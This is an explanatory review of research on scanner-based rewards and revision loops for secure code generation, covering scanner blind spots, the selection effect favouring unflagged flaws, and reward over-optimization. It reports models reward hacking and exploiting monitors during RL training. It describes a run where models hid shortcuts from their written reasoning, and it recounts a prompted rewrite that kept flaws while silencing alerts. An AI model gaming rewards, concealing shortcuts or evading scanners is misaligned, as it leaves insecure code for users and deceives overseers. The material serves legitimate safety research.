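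| Type of flaw | Known flaws | Found by CodeQL | Found by IRIS with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 55 | 22 | 31 |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) | 31 | 4 | 13 |
| Code injection | 21 | 0 | 8 |
| Operating-system command injection | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 120 | 27 | 55 |

Both kinds of label were necessary. The system found 36 flaws with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks. Missing specifications therefore seem to explain many of CodeQL's misses, but 65 flaws still went undetected. For command injection, the researchers attribute the misses to attacks that pass through complicated chains of existing code or through files the program writes, which are hard to trace without running the program.

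Newer tools also miss real flaws. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four traditional scanners, five specialized tools built on language models and two general coding agents on 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java. Incomplete knowledge of library functions limited both traditional and model-based tools, and precise project specifications substantially improved detection. The coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, had the highest recall but still struggled with complex code.

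Some gaps are deliberate. Developers stop using a scanner that raises too many false alarms, so its designers have a reason to leave out alerts that are usually wrong. Khan and colleagues give the example of CogniCrypt, a scanner for cryptography misuse, which does not report alerts from certain third-party libraries. This shortens the reports but leaves any real flaws in those libraries unreported.

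Changes that reduce a scanner's false alarms, which developers would welcome, can also make it miss real flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) took the ten CodeQL queries that raised the most false alarms on a set of vulnerable Java projects and added conditions to suppress common mistakes. The new versions removed 15.8% of the reported paths and locations, but they also lost one of the eight true findings. Eight is too few to estimate how often this happens.

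A scanner may also stay silent because it doesn't finish its analysis. Lipp and colleagues ran CodeQL on the Binutils programs for more than two weeks, with several retries, and got no results. They had to count all 59 known flaws in those programs as missed, almost a third of the flaws in the study. Those misses reflect the difficulty of running CodeQL on Binutils more than the quality of its rules.

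CodeQL visibly failed in that case, but in the 2026 study of C and C++ code, every Semgrep run reported success even though 79% of the cases had warnings that a rule had timed out or that Semgrep could not fully parse the code. Infer also produced thousands of reports from runs that had captured few or no source files. If a reward is based only on the number of alerts, an unfinished scan will count as a clean program, much as invalid Python did in the SecureCodeRL evaluation. The obvious remedy is to check the scanner's error messages and withhold the reward when the analysis is incomplete.

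### When an alert disappears but the flaw remains

An alert can disappear even when the code hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues scanned a vulnerable version of Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters. The 2024 release of Infer raised 298 alerts in the file that the developers later fixed. The 2026 release raised none on the same code because it had not captured any source files. They also cite a study of 114 CodeQL versions, in which CodeQL stopped detecting 21 known vulnerabilities after a version change. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires the same scanner version and settings both times.

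Changing the code can also remove an alert without removing the flaw. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) started with 172 source-to-sink paths CodeQL had detected in real JavaScript packages. They told a language model to rewrite the code but keep the flaw, and with three attempts per path, it silenced the alerts for 26.2% of the paths. Ordinary refactoring by the same model silenced none. Of the silencing rewrites that were within the scope of three scanners, 53% escaped all three. The experiment shows that evasion is possible, but it doesn't show that models learn it from training, because the researchers told the model to keep the flaw.

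Learned detectors, which are machine-learning models trained to classify code as vulnerable or safe, have similar weaknesses. Researchers test them with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model answer wrongly without changing what the program does. Cao and colleagues mention earlier studies that defeated learned detectors this way, and others that obfuscated code, making it hard to read, until a scanner reported it clean. They give no success rates, so it's unclear from their account whether learned detectors are easier to fool than scanners. They note that the changes in those studies were conspicuous and that a human reviewer would probably reject them. An automatic reward won't catch such changes unless developers add a separate check on the code's style.

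Learned detectors can also fail on unaltered code. Hermann and colleagues cite research in which these detectors often did worse than random guessing on real systems. They also cite evidence that language models can appear to detect a flaw when the code they see doesn't contain enough information to tell, which suggests that the models rely on superficial clues. A model trained against a learned judge, such as the one Wu and colleagues used, might therefore learn to avoid those clues instead of writing secure code.

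## Why might a scanner reward favour unseen flaws?

A scanner reward gives the same score to a secure program and to one with a flaw the scanner misses. Training that makes flagged programs rarer can therefore make both kinds of program more common, even if the model learns nothing about the scanner. How much of the increase is secure code depends on what the model wrote before training, and on whether it learns to tell secure code from insecure code or only flagged code from unflagged.

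### What the reward selects

Reinforcement learning on language models usually rewards high scores while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which for a single task amounts to:

```
J(π) = average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

Here y is a program, r(y) is its reward, π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes it, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)] over the programs the model in training writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference, so a small β lets the model change a lot for a little more reward.

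The model that maximizes this objective is

```
π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)
```

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To turn the right-hand side into probabilities, we divide it by its sum over all programs, Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this is the optimum. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting that into the objective leaves

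```
J(π) = β × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]
```

Z does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*.

Two programs with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the starting model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that lowering β does not change this. If the starting model writes an unflagged flaw two and a half times as often as a fix, the optimal model does too.

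If the reward is 1 for a clean report and 0 for an alert, training multiplies the odds of a clean report by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. As β shrinks, flagged programs become very rare and the model approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the starting model restricted to outputs that pass the check. Running the starting model repeatedly and discarding every flagged program would produce the same mix of programs without training. Training avoids the reruns, but in this idealized case a clean report is no better evidence of security than it was before training.

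Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A clean report fits a fix and an unflagged flaw equally well, so as evidence it cannot change how likely one is relative to the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that for one task a model writes 60% flagged flaws, 25% unflagged flaws, 10% real fixes and 5% empty stubs. These numbers are invented. Applying the formula gives:

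| | Flagged flaws | Unflagged flaws | Real fixes | Empty stubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| β = 1 | 35.6% | 40.3% | 16.1% | 8.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 16.9% | 52.0% | 20.8% | 10.4% |
| β = 0.2 | 1.0% | 61.9% | 24.7% | 12.4% |
| Restricted to clean output | 0% | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

The scanner score rises from 40% to 100%. Real fixes rise from 10% to 25% and unflagged flaws from 25% to 62.5%, although the model has learned no new techniques. Every kind of program that passes the scanner becomes 2.5 times as common, because passing programs now make up all of the output instead of 40%.

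Optimizing against the scanner raised the rate of unflagged flaws, so this is evasion in the sense used here. But the share of insecure programs also fell, from 85% to 62.5%. In the idealized case, the model is restricted to output the scanner doesn't flag. Both changes then always occur if the starting model sometimes writes flagged flaws, sometimes unflagged flaws and sometimes fixes.

Adding a unit-test reward that removes only the stubs leaves the programs with unflagged flaws (25%) and the fixes (10%), which then make up 71.4% and 28.6% of what remains. The result is almost the same if the reward averages the two checks, as REAL's does, because with a small β the programs that pass only one check almost disappear.

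The hand-checked Bearer sample gives a rough idea of the effect. If all 42 programs had been answers to the same task, restricting the model to programs the scanner approved would have raised the share of its programs with unflagged flaws from 29% to 44% and lowered the share that were insecure from 50% to 44%.

The task matters because the formula applies to each one separately. The invoice page with no permission check triggers no alert, and neither does a secure version. Every program for that task gets the same reward, so training on it favours none of them. A gap in the scanner's rules therefore doesn't make a flaw more common by itself. The selection effect occurs only on tasks where the model sometimes writes a flaw that the scanner flags and sometimes one that it doesn't, like the item search, where typed text can reach the database by several routes.

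### Preference pairs push the same way

Suppose developers draw two programs at random from the model in the example and use the scanner to choose the better one. In 52% of pairs, both programs get the same verdict, so the comparison provides no training signal. The scanner ranks an unflagged flaw above a flagged one in 30% of pairs, a fix above a flagged flaw in only 12%, and a stub above a flagged flaw in 6%. It never ranks a fix above an unflagged flaw.

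DPO, the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on such pairs by minimizing the average of

```
−log σ( β × log[π(preferred) ÷ π_ref(preferred)]
      − β × log[π(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected)] )
```

where σ is the logistic function again. The two terms come from rearranging the formula for π*. Each is the reward that would explain how far the model has moved on that program, apart from a constant that cancels. DPO therefore fits a hidden reward to the rankings and optimizes for it in one step. If the rankings come from a scanner, the simplest reward that explains them has one value for clean programs and a lower one for flagged programs. This leads to the same formula, and since a clean program always wins, the fit keeps pushing the two values apart, which has the same effect as shrinking β.

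*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from a gradient analysis that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. A model trained on scanner-ranked pairs might therefore learn to avoid the flagged code faster than it learns the fix, and some of the probability taken from the flagged code could go to programs that appear in no pair.

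The source of the pairs also matters. For DiSCo, GPT-4o wrote one program in each pair specifically to be secure. If those programs were secure more often than the model's own clean ones, the model learned something about security from the pairs that it could not have learned from the scanners.

### The case for real learning

The formula assumes that training can adjust each program's probability independently. But a real model uses the same weights to produce all its programs, so a habit it learns on one task carries over to others. This could greatly favour real fixes.

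In the same example with the unit-test reward, a model might be able to adjust only two broad habits, writing secure queries and writing flawed ones, without being able to tell which of its flawed queries the scanner will flag. The secure habit always gets a clean report, while the flawed habit gets one 25 times out of 85, or 29% of the time. With a small β, training now pushes the model towards 100% real fixes, compared with 28.6% in the original calculation. The scanner and the starting programs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the model can learn which flaws the scanner flags.

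The answer therefore depends on which distinction is easier to learn. For SQL injection, the secure habit looks easier, since a parameterized query has much the same form in every program, while the flaws a scanner misses may have little in common. Accidental evasion may also be rare, since ordinary refactoring silenced no alerts in the JavaScript experiment described earlier. But some blind spots cover a whole style of programming, such as any code that relies on a library the scanner has no specifications for. A model could learn to prefer that style as easily as it learns a fix.

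Models also learn only from programs they write. If 10% of a model's programs are real fixes, a group of eight programs has a 57% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is 8%, and training will rarely have a fix to reinforce. A model is also unlikely to write an elaborate way of hiding a flaw by chance, so ordinary flaws that scanners miss are a more likely problem than elaborately hidden ones, at least early in training.

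The difficulty of writing each kind of program also matters. The starting probabilities partly reflect this, since a model that already knows the standard fix will use it often. If the 25% and the 10% in the example were swapped, 62.5% of the restricted model's programs would be real fixes. But a secure program may need extra code, which gives it more chances to fail a functional test. If half of the fixes in the original example failed a unit test, the final mix would be 16.7% fixes and 83.3% unflagged flaws.

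Finally, a trained model may not keep the filtered model's mix. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, of which three are valid. One candidate model nearly matches the filtered mix but is valid only 93% of the time. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is small, the second scores higher on the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximizing reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the divergence penalty only resists this pressure. Some developers drop the penalty, and then every mix of clean programs scores equally well. A scanner-trained model could therefore end up writing nearly all fixes or nearly all unflagged flaws, so the 62.5% in the example should not be read as a forecast.

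### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

The general worry predates scanner rewards and is summed up in Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this experimentally using reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and supplied the "gold" score. The researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models, then optimized a language model against those.

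The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept improving. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results. A divergence penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

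Preference training has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve fits methods like DPO when GPT-4's comparisons are used to measure quality. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), over-optimization is still possible with such methods, but the imperfect measure appears in a different place.

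The SQL example resembles only the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues describe a case where the training score equals true quality plus independent random noise. If the two vary equally, only half of any gain in the score is real, but under their assumptions true quality never falls. In the SQL example, the scanner score gains 60 percentage points and real fixes gain 15, so a quarter of the gain is real. Fixes rise in step with the score throughout, so the example shows evasion without over-optimization. For security to fall while the score improves, the model would have to replace fixes with unflagged flaws, which the scanner reward doesn't directly encourage.

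More recent work makes the limits of an imperfect reward more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence the developers allow. Once K passes about log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization. More data helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the cap by only about 41%.

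These curves don't transfer directly to scanners. A reward model learns from examples, so its errors tend to shrink with more data, whereas a scanner will keep missing the same flaw until someone changes its rules or settings. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the answers with the highest training score also need not be the best. With a scanner, a secure program usually gets the maximum score already, so the reward doesn't push a model that has learned to write secure code away from doing so unless the scanner raises a false alarm.

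### When training hides the behaviour it penalizes

Models have exploited weak checks in other kinds of training. In some reinforcement-learning experiments on coding tasks, models learned to exploit flaws in monitors meant to catch them cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reports consistent reward hacking, in which models earned high scores without doing the intended task. When training penalized divergence from the starting model, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described solving the task honestly. Such a penalty may therefore preserve how a model's reasoning looks but not how the model behaves.

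Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a closer parallel to the scanner problem. In one run, training also acted on the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts, or reward hacks, that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

That share is unlikely to have risen merely because openly discussed shortcuts became rarer, although a scanner's recall can fall for a similar reason, when a model has fixed the flaws it detects. According to the same passage, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It was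 a small run and not part of any production model.

As with a scanner reward, training acted on a visible sign of bad behaviour, and the behaviour continued without the sign. This could happen without the model intending to conceal anything. Before training, it already took shortcuts without mentioning them in 11.2% of cases, and training that discouraged the mentions would favour those cases, just as a scanner reward favours unflagged flaws.

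However, a model can stop mentioning a shortcut without changing its solution, whereas removing a scanner's alert usually requires changing the code, and the most familiar change is often the one that fixes the flaw. Shortcuts can also raise a model's task score, which reinforces them, but a vulnerability usually adds nothing to the score by itself. In the item search, the parameterized query passes the same functional tests as the flawed version, so the flaw has an advantage only if it is easier for the model to write.

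## What happens when a model revises code to satisfy a scanner?

When a model rewrites its code in response to a scanner's alerts, many alerts disappear, but the share of programs that both work and are secure often stays the same or falls. Some rewrites fix the flaw, some clear the alert but leave the program insecure, and many break the program. These revision loops optimize code against a scanner without changing the model's weights, so they show how a model responds to alerts before training has rewarded it for clean reports.

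### How the alerts reach the model

The simplest loop sends the program and the scanner's report back to the model and prompts it for a repair. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) adds a planning step in a method called Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP). The model reads the report from the scanner, Bandit, and proposes several possible fixes. For example, for a database query with a pasted-in table name, it proposed a parameterized query, a list of approved table names and a library that builds queries. The model then tries each proposal, several times if necessary, and the loop stops as soon as Bandit raises no alert.

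In PromSec, a method from Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, the model never receives the report. If Bandit finds a weakness, the software converts the program into a graph, such as a map of its possible execution paths, and a separate neural network alters the graph. The software turns the result back into code, and the language model writes a prompt that could have produced that code. It then answers the new prompt, and the cycle repeats until Bandit finds nothing or the rounds run out. The goal is to minimize

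α × (number of weaknesses the scanner finds) + β × (functional difference from the original program)

where α and β set the balance between the two aims. Nazzal and Khreishah used the guiding scanner to measure security too, so their results can't distinguish fixes from silenced alerts.

Lunghi and colleagues tested both methods against two of their own, Comment and Steering, which interrupt the model while it is still writing. In Comment, the model describes each block of code in a short comment before writing it. When Semgrep raises an alert, the software goes back to the last of these comments, adds a note containing the scanner's message and lets the model continue. Steering adds the alert to the user's instructions, along with a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that Semgrep rule, which the model should follow only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert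 comes back, the model rewrites the program from the beginning, because an early choice, such as importing a risky package, may be the cause.

Comment and Steering, which interrupt the model, used 0.9 to 1.9 times as much output text as writing the program once, compared with up to 24.1 times for the methods that revise finished programs.

### Gains on a second scanner

Alrashedy and colleagues checked FDSP's programs with CodeQL as well as Bandit, the scanner that guided the repairs. These are the results for GPT-4 on PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow:

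| Method | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Asking the model to find and fix security issues | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Giving the model Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

FDSP lowered the Bandit rate by 17.7 percentage points more than simply asking the model to fix its code, but it lowered the CodeQL rate by only 1.9 points more. On two smaller sets of tasks, GPT-4's code had fewer CodeQL alerts after the simple request than after FDSP. For GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, FDSP did better on CodeQL in five of six comparisons.

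The gap shows that most of the extra improvement was specific to the guiding scanner, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was silencing alerts. Bandit raises many alerts that CodeQL doesn't, and some are false alarms that a model can remove without changing the program's security. The researchers didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, because the code depended on databases and other outside systems.

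### How much the scanners missed in model-written code

Lunghi and colleagues avoided this problem by judging security with a check other than the guiding scanners. They used three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the larger Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a more capable model from another developer. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 short tasks with hidden functional and security tests.
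- BaxBench has tasks that call for complete web applications, which the researchers ran and attacked. They used 84 of them.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks chosen because a model could solve them and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. A language-model judge decided whether each program worked and whether it was secure.

The RiskyPy judge is the least certain of these checks. It matched each of two human experts on about 73% of 50 programs, and matched both on 85% of the programs where the experts agreed.

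Before trying any revisions, the researchers measured how well Semgrep and Bandit together identified insecure programs among those that worked. The ranges cover the three models:

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Flagged programs that were insecure (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0–87.3% | 4.2–5.6% | 75.0–83.3% |
| BaxBench | 41.0–66.7% | 32.4–87.5% | 38.6–70.0% |
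| RiskyPy | 45.5–58.0% | 80.0–93.8% | 47.6–61.2% |

On SecEvalPlus, more than 94% of the insecure programs triggered no alert, so a loop could do nothing for them even if the model repaired every flagged line perfectly. Recall was much higher on RiskyPy, but this was partly because its tasks had been chosen to trigger alerts. The scanners flagged 76% to 90% of all working RiskyPy programs, and flagged programs were only slightly more likely to be insecure than the rest. (The 87.5% for BaxBench comes from a model with only 12 working applications. For the other two models, recall was 32% and 42%.)

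*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides a larger comparison, with human-validated labels for 1,080 model-written programs. Of these, 61% were secure. Semgrep cleared nearly the same share, 60%, but its verdict was correct for only 65% of the programs. CodeQL cleared 80% and was correct for 61%. These figures imply that Semgrep flagged a little over half of the insecure programs and CodeQL about a quarter.

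### Clean programs and secure programs

RiskyPy should be the most favourable setting for a revision loop, because most insecure programs there trigger an alert. The table shows how each method changed two measures on RiskyPy, in percentage points, for Qwen 14B, Qwen 72B and DeepSeek in that order. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Method | Working and scanner-clean | Working and secure |
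|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4\*, +27.9\*, +43.8\* | −4.1, −4.1, +13.7\* |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8\*, +29.7\*, +48.4\* | −4.1, −4.6, +9.1 |
| Comment | +24.7\*, +28.8\*, +12.3\* | 0.0, +0.5, −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9\*, +25.1\*, +47.0\* | −2.7, −4.1, +11.9\* |

The share of programs that worked and passed the scanner rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the working-and-secure rate rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. With only 73 tasks, the study could have missed modest gains, such as the 9.1 points for DeepSeek with Semgrep-guided FDSP, but it probably didn't miss large gains for the Qwen models, whose working-and-secure rates mostly fell slightly. PromSec, which is not in the table, lowered both rates on both Qwen models.

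The scanner may account for little of even DeepSeek's improvement. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes its own code without a scanner, raised DeepSeek's working-and-secure rate from 52.5% to 63.5%. The rate was 64.4% with steering and 66.2% with FDSP using Bandit.

The published percentages also make it possible to count unflagged flaws, the measure that matters most for evasion. For Qwen 14B with Semgrep-guided FDSP, the 73 RiskyPy programs divide up as follows:

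| | No revision | After FDSP |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 23 | 20 |
| Works but is insecure, with an alert | 24 | 0 |
| Works but is insecure, with no alert | 6 | 14 |
| Does not work | 20 | 39 |

After revision, neither scanner flags any of the 34 working programs, so a developer relying on them would miss that 14 are insecure. Before revision, 6 of the 53 working programs had a flaw that neither scanner flagged. The other three methods in the earlier table also increased the number of working programs with unflagged flaws for Qwen 14B, to at least 8 or at least 13 depending on the method. For Qwen 72B, over three runs, the number rose from 20 of 219 programs to at least 28 with every method and at least 41 with one. For DeepSeek, the percentages are compatible with either a rise or a fall.

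By this count, optimizing against the scanner led to evasion in both Qwen models, although it changed only their programs, not their weights. But a program can also move into the unflagged row because the model fixed the flagged flaw and left another that the scanner had always missed. The judge's mistakes also make such small counts less certain.

### Solved, silenced and broken

Lunghi and colleagues looked more closely at what happened to individual alerts under Steering. Each case in their count is one program and one Semgrep rule that interrupted it. The totals combine the three benchmarks, with three runs for Qwen 72B and DeepSeek:

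| Model | Solved | Silenced | Broke | Did nothing | Already broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 1 | 9 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| Qwen 72B | 15 | 20 | 51 | 204 | 30 |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 28 | 32 | 220 | 10 |

DeepSeek solved more than twice as many cases as it silenced, while both Qwen models silenced more than they solved. The large "Did nothing" group includes programs that were secure before the alert, so not every case in it is a real flaw that the model ignored.

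The silenced counts are upper limits, since they include properly repaired alerts in programs that have an unrelated flaw elsewhere. There may be many of these, because 34 of the 57 silenced cases come from a rule about unsafe XML parsers, and the usual fix is a simple substitution. The limit also depends on the security check, since a program could count as solved if the tests or the judge missed its remaining flaw.

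The kind of repair seems to matter more than the size of the model. Replacing an XML parser usually takes a small local change, but removing `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, often means restructuring the program around it. DeepSeek solved 21 of its 33 `eval` cases and broke none, while Qwen 72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Steering broke more programs than it repaired for both Qwen 14B and Qwen 72B, even though the larger model has five times as many parameters.

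*Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern with loops that test each repair. The gains were clearest when the model could make a narrow change in one file. Across a whole project, the model often used later rounds to deal with side effects of earlier repairs instead of removing the original flaw.

### Overcompliance

A model can also follow an alert that it should ignore. BaxBench requires each application to listen on the network address 0.0.0.0, which lets it accept connections from outside its container, the isolated environment it runs in. Semgrep flags this address because it can expose an application to the public. In this benchmark the alert is a false alarm, since the tests can't reach the application any other way.

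In 79 of 83 cases where the application had worked before Steering, the models removed the required setting, even though the prompt told them to prioritize the task. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the program working.

Overcompliance can look like better security. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications that the researchers successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. With Bandit-guided FDSP, no attacks succeeded, but only 2.4% of the applications still worked.

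The models didn't act on every alert. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user, which Semgrep flags as risky. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in about half of these cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. They also suggest that future systems could let a model justify keeping flagged code.

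### Repair loops with functional tests

Functional tests can reject many broken repairs, but they don't make a clean report reliable. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o alerts from Bandit and the code-quality checker Pylint for up to ten rounds. The share of programs with security alerts fell from over 40% to 13%. A program that passed its tests could be replaced only by a revision that also passed. If both versions failed, the software kept the one with less serious alerts, so a program could get a cleaner report without ever working.

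In one example from Blyth and colleagues, a program counts the rows in a database table and pastes the table's name into the query. Bandit flags the line, and GPT-4o replaces the name with a placeholder, so the repair looks like a standard parameterized query. Blyth and colleagues describe the alert as resolved, but the new query fails because placeholders can stand only for values, not table names. The program catches the error and returns nothing. In Alrashedy and colleagues' example of FDSP, the model's own list of proposed fixes includes this limit on placeholders.

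Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran a similar loop on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. In each round the model received up to three findings from Bandit, Pylint and Safety, which checks for vulnerable packages. The software kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer findings. Kadam compared the loop with a simpler method in which the model wrote four programs and the software chose among those that passed the tests, preferring the one with the fewest and least serious findings. Both methods used four model calls. Each cell below shows a single program, the best of four and the loop:

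| Model | Flagged programs | Working and secure, CWEval | Working and secure, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7 → 31.2 → 13.8% | 74.9 → 78.2 → 79.9% | 58.5 → 60.5 → 61.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8 → 35.6 → 15.4% | 49.5 → 55.4 → 56.3% | 33.0 → 40.1 → 38.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7 → 38.3 → 16.5% | 47.3 → 50.4 → 52.7% | 30.2 → 37.1 → 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9 → 37.8 → 16.1% | 45.0 → 48.1 → 53.1% | 26.4 → 34.0 → 30.5% |

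The loop improved on a single program in all eight independent comparisons, by 3 to 8 percentage points, so the revisions probably helped. Only two of those gains exceeded the margin of error. Picking the cleanest of four programs is a small-scale version of the filtering described in the previous section. Compared with that, letting the model read the alerts and revise more than halved the share of flagged programs but had no clear advantage on the independent tests.

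The flagged programs came from PythonSecurityEval, but the independent security tests used other tasks, so Kadam's figures can't show what happened to the flaws behind the alerts that disappeared. Some of those alerts may have been harmless, and the tests may cover flaws that the scanners rarely flag.

### Using the scanner as a gate

A scanner can also work as a gate, rejecting any revision that adds an alert. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested this on repeated revisions meant to make general improvements to a program, such as making it faster. They looked for latent security degradation, their term for when a revision removes or weakens a safeguard without triggering an alert. For instance, a model might delete a function that validates user input and leave nothing that matches a scanner rule. A language-model reviewer compared the program's hidden security problems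 before and after the revisions.

This happened in 12.5% of revision sequences without the gate and 20.8% with it. The selection effect from the previous section could explain the increase. If the gate rejects harmful changes that raise alerts, harmful changes that don't raise alerts will make up a larger share of those that get through. But if both rates cover the 96 GPT-4o sequences that the researchers describe, they represent 12 and 20 cases, and the difference could be due to chance. The rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers also required each revision to pass tests, stay within a size limit, and preserve the program's existing safeguards.

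Repeated rewriting can also weaken a program even when no scanner is involved. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that only 27% of revisions made with security-focused prompts produced a net security improvement, mostly in the first three rounds. Later rounds often added subtler flaws. If flaws that the scanner misses increase during a scanner loop, the rewriting could be part of the cause, so a comparison without a scanner, such as Self-Refine, is useful.

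### Assistants that fix alerts

Some tools aim to clear a project's existing alerts, so a clean re-scan is an obvious measure of success. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) says that leading earlier tools either checked only that the warning had disappeared or relied on weak checks, such as asking a language model to rank possible fixes.

The assistant CodeCureAgent first checks whether a warning is real, then repairs the code for real warnings and marks false alarms to be ignored. This could help prevent overcompliance. In one example, SonarQube flags an apparently unused piece of data for deletion, but another library uses it to generate code, so deleting it would break the program.

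CodeCureAgent accepts a change only if the project still builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear and the project's tests pass. It produced an acceptable change for 96.8% of 1,000 SonarQube warnings in Java projects. The researchers then inspected one warning for each of 291 rules. In that sample, 89.0% of the changes passed the automatic checks, and the researchers judged 86.3% to be correct. The small gap suggests that building and testing the project catches most bad repairs. But the warnings covered general code quality as well as security, and ordinary tests are more likely to reveal a broken feature than a remaining vulnerability.

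The option to ignore a warning also lets the assistant suppress real ones. It classified about 30% of the 1,000 warnings as false alarms, and about 8% of its classifications in the inspected sample were wrong. If it dismisses a real security flaw, the re-scan will be clean, and the tests will pass because the code hasn't changed.

### What revision loops can show about training

Revision loops show which scanner-clean programs a model can produce and how often they are secure. This matters for training because a scanner reward, even combined with functional tests, is the same for solved and silenced cases. Qwen 14B had nine silenced cases for each solved one, so if training began with a similar mix, it would reward far more insecure programs than fixes. DeepSeek would start with a much larger share of solved cases.

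But a loop can't show what a model would learn from those rewards, since nothing carries over to the next program. In a loop, the model also reads a description of the problem, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may receive only a score and have to find a repair by trial and error. A loop usually revises only flagged programs, while training can change how the model writes all of its code.

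Training would probably also change how often each kind of failure occurs. An overcompliant BaxBench application would score low on a functional test that tried to connect to it, so the model could learn to keep the required setting, but the same test would not penalize a silenced alert.

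## Do models trained for secure code pass stricter checks?

Models trained to write secure code often fail stricter checks. SVEN, SafeCoder and CodeGuard+, three well-known methods for getting safer code from language models, all produced large gains when researchers used scanners to measure security alone. Much of the gain disappeared when researchers also required the code to work, mainly because many programs no longer did. Scanners also missed many flaws in this code, but the audits don't show whether the methods made such flaws more common.

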